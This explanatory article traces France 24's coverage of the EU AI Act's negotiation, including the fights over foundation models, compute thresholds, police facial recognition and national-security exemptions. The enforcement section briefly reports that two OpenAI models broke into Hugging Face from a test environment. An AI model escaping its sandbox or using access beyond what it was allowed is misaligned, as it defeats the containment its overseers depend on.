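# France 24's Talking Europe and the EU AI Act, 2023–2024

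## What is Talking Europe, and what did it broadcast about the AI Act?

Talking Europe is a weekly programme about European Union politics on France 24, France's state-owned international news channel. It consists of short interviews and debates, mostly with politicians, and France 24 also makes a French version called Ici l'Europe. In 2023 and 2024 the EU negotiated and adopted the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which regulates artificial intelligence systems according to the risk they pose. Benifei, one of the two politicians who steered it through the European Parliament, calls it the world's first comprehensive regulatory framework on AI. The negotiators explained their positions on television and radio before the wording was final, so viewers can now compare what they said with the law.

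### The programme

France 24's *Talking Europe* has a Saturday slot at 7:15pm. France 24 describes it as a debate among politicians, activists and researchers, and a "long-format" interview with a guest of the week. Eight editions from April and early May 2024 ran from 11 minutes 33 seconds to 12 minutes 48 seconds. There are usually two editions a week, and the formats vary. On 26 April 2024 they were an interview with Philippe Lamberts, co-chair of the Greens in the European Parliament, and a discussion of Basque and Catalan politics. A week later both were interviews, one with the former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta and one with the president of Georgia. Armen Georgian was the interviewer that spring. Listings from early 2026 name Douglas Herbert as an interviewer.

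Twelve minutes is a short time to discuss a law of 113 articles and 13 annexes. A guest can state a position and perhaps answer one hard question about it. France 24's written accounts are shorter still. It tends to publish a fairly full summary with quotations for interviews, but may publish only an introductory paragraph for debates. Its text on an April 2024 edition about the Nordic welfare model names no guests.

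A European Parliament grant co-financed the spring 2023 edition on AI, and France 24 published a disclaimer with it that Parliament had no part in preparing the programme. The funding matters a little because Parliament was a party to the negotiation and both guests were members of Parliament. The disclaimer does not cover the choice of guests, and a debate between two members of Parliament leaves out the national governments on the other side of the negotiation.

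The grant alone does not show that France 24 was deferential. Only two of the seven people it interviewed between 5 April and 3 May 2024 sat in the European Parliament. One was Manfred Weber, leader of the Parliament's largest group, the centre-right European People's Party. When Weber complained on air about the number of illegal migrants, France 24 added to its written account that the Parliament's own research service had counted significantly more legal migrants than irregular ones.

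### How the EU makes a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the bill. The European Parliament and the Council then amend it separately. Citizens elect the Parliament's members (MEPs). In the Council, ministers from the member states' governments vote, normally by a majority of at least 55% of the states with at least 65% of the population. The Council's presidency rotates among the governments every six months, and the government holding it negotiates for the rest. The bill becomes law only when Parliament and Council adopt the same wording.

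In Parliament, a committee first works on the bill under an MEP called the rapporteur, who writes the report and later leads the negotiation. The AI Act had two rapporteurs, whom Euronews (2024) introduced as Dragoș Tudorache, a liberal and former interior minister of Romania, and Brando Benifei, a socialist who was among the youngest Italians ever elected to Parliament. Once Parliament and Council have each settled a position, their negotiators meet the Commission in closed sessions called trilogues to seek a common text. National parliaments have no vote at this stage, but they can send opinions. Le Grip (2023), in *L’harmonisation des règles concernant l’intelligence artificielle*, presented one to the European affairs committee of France's National Assembly on 15 November 2023, about three weeks before the talks ended.

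Until December 2023, there were three versions of the AI Act: the Commission's draft, the Council's version and Parliament's. A co-rapporteur who told an interviewer in the summer of 2023 what "the law" would do was usually describing Parliament's version, and might have to concede parts of it by Christmas.

### The AI Act, its tiers and its dates

The Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do. Euronews' *La réglementation fera-t-elle de l'UE la puissance la plus fiable* (2025) lists four levels, from minimal to unacceptable. The highest level covers practices that the law bans outright, such as scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, or "social scoring", which means rating people on their behaviour and then treating them worse in an unrelated part of life. High-risk systems come next. Some are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, like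 lifts and medical devices; others serve purposes listed in the Act, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets welfare benefits. Companies may sell these systems, but first they have to assess and document the risks, check the training data and design the product so that a person can oversee it. The third level mostly requires disclosure. People should know when they are talking to a chatbot, and anyone who publishes a deepfake in the course of their work has to say so. The lowest level covers everything else, such as spam filters, and the Act adds almost no rules for it. Because the levels apply to uses, the same software can be harmless in one workplace and high-risk in another. A model like the one behind ChatGPT has no single use, so it fitted the scheme badly and, after a long dispute, got its own rules.

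The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 (European Parliament, 2022). In *La costruzione dell'AI Act*, Benifei (2025) recalls its political purpose as wider than regulating a new technology. It was also meant to reaffirm a European model of government that puts fundamental rights first. The Council settled its position before Parliament did, on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The governments had therefore more or less finished their first round of talks before most people had heard of ChatGPT, which would dominate the second round.

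Parliament was still working on the AI Act when ChatGPT appeared. By 22 March 2023, AFP was reporting in Firstpost's *ChatGPT shakes up European Union's plans to regulate artificial intelligence* (2023) that the chatbot had upset the EU's plans. In April, Axel Voss, a German MEP whom DW described as one of the main drafters, pointed out that AI had been less advanced when the Commission wrote its proposal two years earlier. MEPs postponed the committee vote due on 26 April and gave their political groups until 11 May to agree, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT*. *Le Parlement européen veut mieux encadrer ChatGPT* (Aronssohn, 2023) reported that MEPs first approved the bill on 11 May and wanted additional bans and a better response to ChatGPT.

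The full Parliament voted on 14 June 2023. The official record, the European Parliament's *Akt o umetni inteligenci* (2023), quotes Benifei telling the chamber just before the vote that he and Tudorache were "very proud to present you this compromise text". The text passed with 499 votes in favour, 28 against and 93 abstentions, according to a Euronews (2023) programme with three MEPs. One of them, the Swedish conservative Arba Kokalari, had voted against it because of the limits on facial recognition, which became one of the two hardest subjects of the autumn. The vote gave the co-rapporteurs a mandate to negotiate but did not make the text law.

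The trilogues started the same day. Agence Europe's *MEPs call on Commission to involve Parliament in work on global rules* dates the first to 14 June and the second to 18 July. Benifei called the July meeting the first *political* negotiation, so the June session was presumably little more than an opening. Spain had taken over the Council's presidency by the July meeting. At a conference on 21 June, covered in Agence Europe's *AI Act, Brando Benifei plans to raise issue*, Benifei was already worried about the calendar and wanted to use the talks to get parts of the Act working early.

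The last trilogue opened on 6 December 2023 and ended on 8 December with a provisional deal, after what Baccini (2024) describes as a 36-hour marathon. Parliament's committees approved the result in February 2024, the full Parliament on 13 March and the Council on 21 May. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024. DW had expected this to happen in early 2025, while Euronews, writing in the week after the March vote, had expected it in May 2024.

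### The spring 2023 edition

The relevant edition of Talking Europe is *The artificial intelligence revolution: Is the EU ready for what's coming?*, a debate between two MEPs. It dates from spring 2023, no earlier than 22 March, because it refers to an open letter of that date. It most likely aired while Parliament was still rewriting its version of the bill. The record is France 24's programme text, not a transcript, so it is better evidence of how France 24 presented the subject than of what either MEP argued.

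France 24 pointed to two things then in the news. The first was a batch of fake images of Emmanuel Macron and Donald Trump. Images like these spread widely on social media that March, showing Trump wrestling with police officers and Macron in the middle of street protests against his pension reform. People had made them within minutes using image generators.

The images suited an argument for regulation because the bill already dealt with them. The Commission's 2021 draft would have required users of an AI system to disclose deepfakes. Article 50 of the final Act keeps that duty, with a lighter version for obvious satire and art, and also requires the companies that supply the generators to mark their systems' output in a machine-detectable form. This second duty is important because the disclosure rule applies only to "deployers", the Act's word for those who use an AI system under their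 own authority. A private person playing with an image generator at home does not count as one. Many of the pictures circulating in March 2023 came from people who would not have had to label them. The marking duty covers those pictures when they are generated, though it helps only if the mark survives cropping and screenshots.

The second item was the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on catastrophic risks. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio were among the signatories. France 24 wrongly summarised it as a call for an "end" to such experiments. The signatories asked AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. The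 letter explicitly left other AI development alone, so ChatGPT could stay online and work on medical software could continue. Training of even the largest models could resume after the pause.

| | France 24's summary | The letter |
|---|---|---|
| What should happen | An end | A pause |
| For how long | For good, by implication | At least six months |
| To what | Giant AI experiments | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 |

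The letter was closer to the EU's project than the summary suggested. Its signatories wanted to use the six-month pause to build safeguards, including dedicated AI regulators, auditing and certification, and watermarks to help people tell real content from synthetic. The AI Act has some version of all of these. A viewer who relied on the summary would have seen a choice between abolishing advanced AI and regulating it, with the EU on the moderate side.

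The AI Act does not include the pause that the signatories wanted. Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge of the file, rejected the idea four days after Parliament's June vote. Breton (2023), in *Artificial intelligence*, declared that this was not the time to "press the pause button" and compared AI to the early motor car, which first gave people freedom and then, after accidents, led to traffic rules. In his view, start-ups needed regulation to innovate with legal certainty. The signatories worried instead that laboratories were training systems that their makers could not understand or predict. Breton's analogy does not really address this worry, since road safety rules came after the accidents.

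### Benifei on Talking Europe

No published text of a Talking Europe interview with Benifei from 2023 or 2024 has been found. He did give interviews elsewhere. In *Parlement européen*, L'Hostis interviewed him on the radio station Euradio three days after the June vote. France 24 interviewed Tudorache shortly before the December talks, in *AI requires broad 'oversight, safeguards because of impact and versatility they have'*, but nothing identifies the interview as part of Talking Europe, and it takes the form of a live link in a news bulletin.

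Benifei appeared on the programme later, in France 24's *'We will not accept to be treated badly'* (2026), an interview of twelve and a half minutes dated 6 February 2026. He was the guest as chair of Parliament's delegation for relations with the United States, and most of the interview concerned trade and the quarrel over Greenland. Benifei argued that Washington had become more reasonable once European governments threatened real consequences, and that the EU's new trade agreement with India showed it had alternatives. He also called the Italian prime minister's approach to Donald Trump "very bad". He saw AI as a tool for enforcing trade rules, and warned that Europe had to close the gap with the United States and China in computing power and capital. France 24's summary contains no claim about what the AI Act requires.

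The Act rarely appears elsewhere in the listings either. Between 5 April and 3 May 2024, shortly after Parliament voted on the Act and before the Council did, France 24 put out nine editions, none of them about the Act. The closest was an interview about over-regulation with the head of BusinessEurope, the employers' federation. By early 2026 AI came up more often, usually as a threat to something else. France 24 asked Michael McGrath, the commissioner for democracy and justice, whether deepfakes were advancing faster than the EU's rules. He said that AI needed "guardrails" and that the Commission should be ready to propose more if the existing ones fell short.

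In late May 2026, France 24's *Talking Europe* broadcast a special edition on AI, *Europe's fight to stay in the AI race*, which asked much the same question as in 2023, whether the EU was ready. This time the reporters visited a supercomputer in Luxembourg and training schemes in rural Ireland, and the economist Philippe Aghion warned that jobs might disappear before new ones arrived. Near the end, the programme raised the need for safeguards and reported that 84 percent of Europeans say AI at work requires careful management.

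## What was the fight over foundation models, and how was it settled?

The Commission's 2021 draft attached duties to particular uses, so it had no obvious place for foundation models, the large models that other companies can adapt to many tasks. The Brussels think tank Bruegel, in *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, called the draft a poor fit for these models, which can turn out to have abilities their developers never planned. The draft also put duties on the wrong company. A small firm that built its recruitment tool on GPT-4 would have had to answer for training data that only OpenAI had seen.

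### Parliament's duties for foundation models

Parliament's June 2023 negotiating text filled the gap with a new Article 28b, which the law firm Sidley summarised in *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023). A developer would have had to identify and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document any that remained. It could have used only training data it had examined for problems such as bias. It would also have had to test the model throughout development, write instructions for the companies building on it, and register it in an EU database.

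When the committees approved the plan in May, the European Parliament's *AI Act* listed extra duties for developers of generative models, which produce text, images or sound. Developers would have to disclose that AI made the content, design the models not to generate illegal material, and publish summaries of the copyrighted data used in training.

Article 28b covered every foundation model, large or small, including those that developers gave away. Some of its duties were very ambitious. For instance, developers had to show "adequate" interpretability at a time when researchers could explain only fragments of what went on inside a large language model. The governments that later complained about untested rules had a reasonable objection to particular duties like this one, but not to having any duties at all.

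### The paper from France, Germany and Italy

By the autumn the negotiators were discussing a graduated version, with heavier duties for the models likely to have the most impact. Then France, supported by Germany and Italy, opposed any binding rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives walked out two hours early from a meeting that Taylor Wessing (2023), another law firm, dates to 9 November.

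About nine days later Italy, France and Germany set out their alternative in a "non-paper" (EU jargon for an unofficial position), *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They maintained that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such". On this view the danger lies in what an organisation such as a bank or a police force does with a model, so the law should deal with that organisation.

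They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for the models themselves. Each developer would have to publish a model card, a short document giving the model's size, intended use and limits, and the results of bias studies and security tests. A governance body could check the cards and make suspected violations public. There would be no sanctions at first. The EU could introduce them only if developers repeatedly failed to correct breaches, and only after an observation period and an impact assessment.

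The three governments also opposed two tiers of duties. According to a Reuters report, Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), they thought that if the rules bound only the big, mostly American providers, customers might trust the smaller European ones less. This argument is odd if the governments were trying to protect their start-ups, since two tiers were the obvious way to do that. Perhaps they expected the start-ups to grow into the upper tier.

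Their paper names no company, but almost everyone who reported on it did. Taylor Wessing wrote that Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral feared a massive disadvantage against American and Chinese competitors. Meyer (2023) pointed out in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that the German industrial groups SAP and Bosch had invested in Aleph Alpha, and that Mistral co-founder Cédric O, Emmanuel Macron's digital minister until the year before, led the company's lobbying. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications and not technology if it wanted to compete at the top level.

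The economic worry was reasonable. Testing and paperwork cost a company of a few dozen people proportionally much more than they cost Google. But most European AI companies build on foundation models trained by someone else, and they need the developer to tell them what is in the model. The three governments accepted this need when they made model cards compulsory. Axel Voss, the German MEP, replied that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information, as Parliament was asking.

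A parliament official told Euractiv (2023) that the paper was "a declaration of war", but the two sides were closer on documentation than that suggests. They disagreed about whether a developer must also reduce the risks it finds, and whether anyone can punish a developer that does nothing.

### Tudorache's interview on France 24

France 24 put the three governments' case to Tudorache in its news interview with him in Strasbourg. The interview is undated, but the most likely date is 20 November 2023, when Parliament opened a session there. OpenAI's board had sacked its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November, and the joint paper had been in the news for about a day. The transcript was generated automatically and turns ChatGPT into "CGP", so Tudorache's exact words are less certain than his meaning.

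The interviewer first asked about Altman's firing. Tudorache declined to guess why the board had acted, but thought the episode showed the need for oversight and safeguards. It did not strictly support that conclusion, because nothing in Parliament's text governed who ran an AI company. But it was awkward for supporters of self-regulation. OpenAI had given a non-profit board the power to put its mission above its investors, which is about as much self-restraint as companies accept. Within days of the interview, Altman was back and most of that board had gone.

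Asked whether he favoured self-regulation, Tudorache replied that it was not Parliament's position. He said Parliament had been the first institution to see the need for rules on foundation models and had voted for them by a very large majority, while the Council's 2022 position contained nothing on them. The Council's text did not mention foundation models by name, but it did have a section on "general-purpose AI systems", which left most of the detail for the Commission to settle later. Tudorache did not say why the governments were wrong to want the law to cover only applications, and Voss's reply answers that point better.

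He was firmest on procedure. He said Parliament was negotiating with the Spanish presidency, not with France, Germany and Italy, and that the presidency had to bring a position that represented the whole Council. He was right about the rules, but the presidency needed a majority behind it. Governments can block a law in the Council if at least four of them, with more than 35% of the EU's population, oppose it. France, Germany and Italy have about 47%, so they needed only one more country.

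The interviewer asked whether the three might torpedo the Act. "I wouldn't say that," Tudorache answered, adding that missing the 6 December deadline would not be the end of the world. Kai Zenner, Voss's adviser in Parliament, had been less calm. He recalled in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that on the day of the walkout he would have put the chance of the Act passing at 0% or 10%. Tudorache's composure is weak evidence of what he privately expected, because negotiators rarely say on television that their bill is failing. But he turned out to be right, as the December talks produced a deal.

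The interviewer suggested that Europe's regulations would keep it small while American companies grew. Tudorache replied that nothing in Parliament's position prevented companies from growing, and that transparency and accountability were the "bare minimum" they owed the public. But the start-ups were making a weaker claim, which was about cost. Article 28b made no allowance for a developer's size, so he did not have a very good answer to that claim in November, though the final law addresses it better.

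He also expected the EU to be the first jurisdiction with "hard law" on AI instead of voluntary commitments, but China's binding rules on generative AI had already taken effect that August. Deutsch (2023), in *European regulators agree to landmark regulation of AI tools like ChatGPT*, more carefully described the EU's rules as the first firm guardrails outside Asia.

The last question was how worried people should be if there were no law. Tudorache said that governments had spent the autumn on existential threats, but AI also posed everyday risks of bias and discrimination in banks, insurance companies, schools and hospitals, and "this is what our legislation is about". This was a good argument for passing the Act but a weak one for regulating foundation models, because the three governments agreed that the law should cover a bank's use of AI. Amnesty International's *EU* connected the everyday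 risks to the dispute over foundation models, which Tudorache had not done. Amnesty's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, pointed to the unregulated systems that states already used to assess welfare claims and predict crime, and accused the three governments of endangering the protections against all such uses for the sake of one dispute.

### The settlement

In late November the Commission offered a compromise that replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". Meyer called it "weak sauce" compared with what Parliament wanted, and thought the talks would probably run into 2024. But negotiators settled the matter early in the marathon talks in December, according to *Europe reaches a deal on the world's first comprehensive AI rules*, an Associated Press report published by Michigan Public. The final Act has two tiers, which the three governments had opposed, and only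 the upper tier includes Parliament's proposed duty to reduce risks.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Three governments, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | All models | All models, through model cards | All models, with an exemption for open source |
| Training data | Summary of copyrighted data, for generative models | Nothing specific | Copyright policy and summary of training content, for all models |
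| Assessing and reducing risks | All models | No binding duty | Models with systemic risk |
| Registration | EU database, all models | None | Developers notify the Commission of models with systemic risk |
| Sanctions | Yes | None at first | Fines, from August 2026 |

"Systemic risk" is the Act's label for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. Developers of these models must also evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattack. The draft of 6 December, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), already included the open-source exemption. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, and open-source developers must still meet the copyright duties.

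### The compute threshold

The negotiators chose to identify upper-tier models by the amount of computation used to train them. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text in force since July 2026, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication). A developer can contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as upper-tier, or change the threshold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that training a model at that level costs tens of millions of euros.

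Developers can estimate the figure before training starts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for standard language models:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words it trains on. The 6 is there because each token requires about two operations per parameter when the model processes it and about four more when training adjusts the parameters.

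Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the size of the largest Llama model that Meta released in 2024, takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, more than three times the threshold. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22, about 1/120 of the threshold. The smaller model may be exempt from even the basic duties, because the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose only above 10^23 operations.

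Mistral's first model, released in September 2023, had about 7 billion parameters and would have needed some 240 trillion training tokens to reach the upper tier. The threshold therefore gave the start-ups much of the relief they wanted, as long as they stayed small.

Computation is easy to count but only loosely related to danger. The Commission calls it an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. As training methods improve, the same amount of computation produces more capable models, so models that fall below a fixed threshold gradually become more capable. The threshold can also miss models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, because the guidelines do not count the computation used to train the large model.

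### France's last resistance

France kept fighting after December. France 24's *EU's AI Act*, an episode of the channel's technology programme Tech 24, has the subtitle "France fighting to bitter end in bid to protect its startups, reports say". According to the introduction to a report by the tech editor, Peter O'Brien, the law should have been almost "done and dusted", but France was "causing trouble". The episode most likely dates from January 2024, since the governments' ambassadors, including France's, unanimously approved the text on 2 February. The words "reports say" suggest that France 24 was relaying other outlets' reporting and had not confirmed the story itself.

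Later that month Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, announced a partnership with Mistral and a small investment in it. The deal made Mistral a less convincing symbol of independence from American technology, though it did not disprove the company's complaints about compliance costs.

### The Code of Practice and enforcement

The governments' idea of a code survived, but backed by law. The Act's duties for models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Code of Practice, published that July, describes measures that developers can take to meet them. Signing is voluntary. A developer that signs can expect the Commission to concentrate on whether it keeps to the code, and any fine may be lower. One that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies, and can expect more questions. Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed, while Meta refused.

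In Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*, Benifei and the Irish MEP Michael McNamara, who co-chaired Parliament's working group on AI, called the code a compromise and a first level of protection, but worried about its implementation.

The Commission could not enforce the duties during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order developers to withdraw them from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect.

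Benifei soon pressed the AI Office, the Commission department in charge, to be more active. In July 2026 two OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment, and he complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents some of the developers, found the requests less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", and noted extra questions for models with systemic risk. The requests went to more than thirty developers and covered safety and copyright, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act a más de 30* (2026), a post on the Spanish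 technology blog TIC's en la Web. If that number is right, the evaluation unit has about one person per developer. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's report for the Future of Life Institute, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

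## What was the fight over biometric surveillance, and who gave way?

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance by matching their features, usually their faces, against a database. The AI Act treats it differently depending on when the matching happens, as Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains. "Real-time" systems identify people as they pass the camera. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of police cameras in a shopping mall that look for wanted people. "Post" systems search existing material, for example when detectives run last week's footage of a robbery through similar software. Unlocking a phone with your face is neither, because the phone only checks whether you are its owner.

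The Commission's 2021 draft banned police from using real-time biometric surveillance in public places, with exceptions for finding victims, preventing attacks and tracing suspects. Benifei thought this too weak. At an event with the Reclaim Your Face coalition of 76 NGOs, described in Patrick Breyer's *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States*, he objected that the draft did not cover recordings or private spaces and that it had exceptions for criminal investigations. He promised to do his best to get a complete ban through Parliament. He also argued that Parliament had to propose a very comprehensive ban because the Council had "a very different stance". Parliament was still preparing its position at the time, and Benifei may already have expected to concede part of the ban.

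### What Parliament and the governments wanted

Parliament's June 2023 text banned all real-time identification of people in public spaces, whether by face or by a trait such as the way they walk. All seven political groups had agreed to the draft, according to *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023) by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups. The text still let police search recordings with a court's permission, as a concession to the centre-right European People's Party (EPP).

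The EPP then tabled amendments to bring back the Commission's exceptions. Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying* reports that the move caused surprise in Parliament. In the debate on 13 June, the French EPP member Geoffroy Didier accused the other groups of putting ideology before safety. Tudorache replied that they did not want mass surveillance. The Bulgarian socialist Petar Vitanov predicted that people who wanted to hide would manage to, and that innocent people would suffer. That is a reasonable argument against using surveillance to catch a careful terrorist, but a weaker one against using it to find a lost child. Parliament rejected the amendments the next day.

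Kokalari, the Swedish conservative who voted against the whole bill, made the opposing case on Euronews. She said in Mc Mahon and Laliberte's *Brussels, my love?* that Parliament was "shutting the door" on the technology even for terrorism and child kidnapping. This was true only of real-time use, since police could still have searched recordings, though recordings are not much help in finding out where a kidnapped child is now.

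The campaigners worried about everyone else who walks past the camera. People who feel watched may stay away from a protest, and a system that makes more mistakes with some ethnic groups will send the police after more innocent people from those groups. *Recital 32* in the Act's preamble accepts both concerns, warning that real-time identification can discourage people from assembling and that technical errors can have discriminatory effects.

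Most governments wanted the exceptions. The civil liberties group Statewatch reported in *Plans to loosen controls on law enforcement use of artificial intelligence* that France, which held the Council's presidency in early 2022, had proposed looser rules for police. The German liberal MEP Svenja Hahn said at the Reclaim Your Face event that Germany was the only government in the Council to oppose biometric surveillance, because its coalition agreement required it to.

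### The June 2023 interview on France 24

On the day of Parliament's vote, France 24 interviewed Ella Jakubowska, whom EUbusiness describes as a senior policy adviser at EDRi. The news interview was not identified as an edition of Talking Europe. The presenter noted that the police exceptions could return in the talks with the governments, as they later did.

The presenter then asked about the French government's wish to use facial recognition at the 2024 Paris Olympics. Jakubowska answered that there was "absolutely no evidence" that such surveillance kept people safer. She did not correct the mistake in the question. The law France had adopted for the Games a month earlier let software look for things such as abandoned bags and crowd surges but ruled out facial recognition. Her answer was also too strong, since British police had already arrested wanted people after real-time facial matches.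 A few arrests don't show that a city is safer, though, and it is fair to ask governments for better evidence before they scan everyone.

She then discussed predictive policing, which uses data to guess who will commit a crime, and the Dutch benefits scandal. She said the Dutch government had predicted who was cheating on benefits from data such as where people lived and came from. People were falsely accused and lost their jobs or had their children taken away, and some killed themselves.

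In the automatic transcript, she calls this the "Siri case", presumably SyRI, a fraud-detection system that a Dutch court stopped in 2020. But the scandal that broke up families was a separate one over childcare benefits, in which the tax authority used its own risk model. Neither system used facial recognition. The example supports the more general point that officials can do great harm with a discriminatory score before anyone stops them.

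The final law also narrowed Parliament's ban on predictive policing. Police may not assess someone's risk of offending *solely* from a profile or personality traits, but may use software to support a human assessment that already rests on facts linked to a crime. Spain, which negotiated for the governments that autumn, already used predictive policing, and in October its ambassador defended it to the other governments as an important tool.

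### The autumn and the December marathon

The law firm Akin's summary, *Differing Views on Prohibiting Biometric Surveillance in the EU AI Act* (2023), reports that on 21 September 2023 Benifei named biometric surveillance and copyright as the two largest issues still open. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European Parliament will not compromise on fundamental rights* reports that on 15 November he told a privacy conference that Parliament would not compromise on fundamental rights and privacy. The refusal was somewhat less convincing because he added, "We want an agreement, we feel the urgency."

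In the 36-hour talks that December, the police exceptions were harder to settle than foundation models. Baccini (2023), in *The world’s first legislation on artificial intelligence developments and uses*, identified the exceptions as the chapter that threatened to stall the talks. An official who was there recalled that the negotiators didn't reach the prohibitions until 6am, when they were already exhausted.

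Spain wanted to finish before the European elections of June 2024 and before Viktor Orbán's Hungary took over the Council presidency that July. Parliament also had reasons to hurry, and probably had more to lose, because if the talks had collapsed, police could have gone on using real-time facial recognition wherever national law allowed it.

### What the law allows

Article 5, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, bans police from using real-time identification in publicly accessible places unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. They may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life or safety. They may also use it to find suspects in 16 listed types of crime, including murder, rape and armed robbery, if the offence carries a maximum sentence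 of at least four years.

Before its police can use these systems, a country must pass a law that says which of these uses it permits. The police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and get approval from a judge or an independent authority for each use, with limits on time, place and the people concerned. In an emergency they can start at once but must request approval within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop immediately and delete everything.

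The rule for recordings is looser. Under Article 26 of EU Monitor's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), police looking for a suspect must request approval within 48 hours, but not when they are first trying to identify a face from a crime scene. Baccini had reported in December that the deal limited such searches to serious crimes, but the final text refers only to "a criminal offence". It forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a specific missing person.

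| | Parliament, June 2023 | Council, December 2022 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time use by police | Banned | Allowed for listed purposes | Allowed for three purposes |
| Suspects police may look for in real time | None | 32 types of crime, plus others carrying five years or more | 16 types of crime carrying four years or more |
| Real-time use by others, such as shops | Banned | Not banned | Not banned, but high-risk |
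| Recordings | Serious crimes, with a court's approval | No special approval | Any crime, usually with approval |
| National security | No exemption | Exempt | Exempt |

Parliament gave way on the main point, accepting a set of conditions instead of Benifei's "complete ban". The three purposes in Article 5 are close to those in the EPP amendments it had voted down in June. In return, the governments accepted a shorter list of crimes, a deadline for emergency approvals and some control over recordings. The conditions are stricter than those in the Commission's draft.

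### A missing child at a station

Parliament's June text would have forbidden police from scanning the crowd at a large railway station to find a seven-year-old who had disappeared there. The final Act permits this if national law does. Police need not show that anyone has abducted the child, because the Act covers searches for "missing persons".

The police would ask a judge for permission to use the cameras in that station for, say, six hours, to look for a match to one photograph. If they thought the case was too urgent to wait, they could start first and send the request within a day. They would also have to notify the data protection authority and the authority that supervises AI products. According to the Commission's guidelines, as summarised in Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone takes any action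 based on it that has legal consequences.

To find one child, the system has to scan everybody. If 50,000 people pass the cameras and the software wrongly matches one face in 10,000, it produces about five false alarms. In a search for a child, officers can check these quickly and with little harm. A list of 1,000 suspects would produce many more, and each could lead police to stop an innocent person.

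If the police searched that morning's recordings instead, the Act would not require a judge's approval, because the child is not a suspect. Some countries treat the search for a missing person as an administrative matter rather than a criminal one. In those cases, the guidelines treat even a real-time scan as outside the ban, and the EU's general data protection law applies instead.

### France and the national-security exemption

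These conditions don't apply to systems that a state uses exclusively for national security. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) traced this exemption largely to France. The three journalists analysed more than 100 documents from meetings of the governments' ambassadors, and Investigate Europe published the investigation with partners including the French outlet Disclose. In November 2022 France's representative insisted that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Eight other governments later supported the French position. "This battle was one of the toughest and we lost it," a source in Parliament told the journalists.

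They also found a French note of 24 November 2023 about systems that sort people by traits such as religion or political views. France wanted police to be able to use them to search for someone displaying a belief, for instance by wearing a badge, if that person was involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. The final ban on such sorting has an exception for law enforcement.

The Act's national-security exemption covers only systems used exclusively for that purpose, so a police force that also uses its cameras to catch thieves has to follow the Act. The journalists therefore went too far when they concluded that police with national-security concerns could now "freely" target climate protests. Constitutions and human rights law also still apply, as the Dutch lawyer Anton Ekker told them. But a government makes the first judgement about its own national security, and the legal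 scholar Rosamunde van Brakel pointed out that oversight usually starts after the violation.

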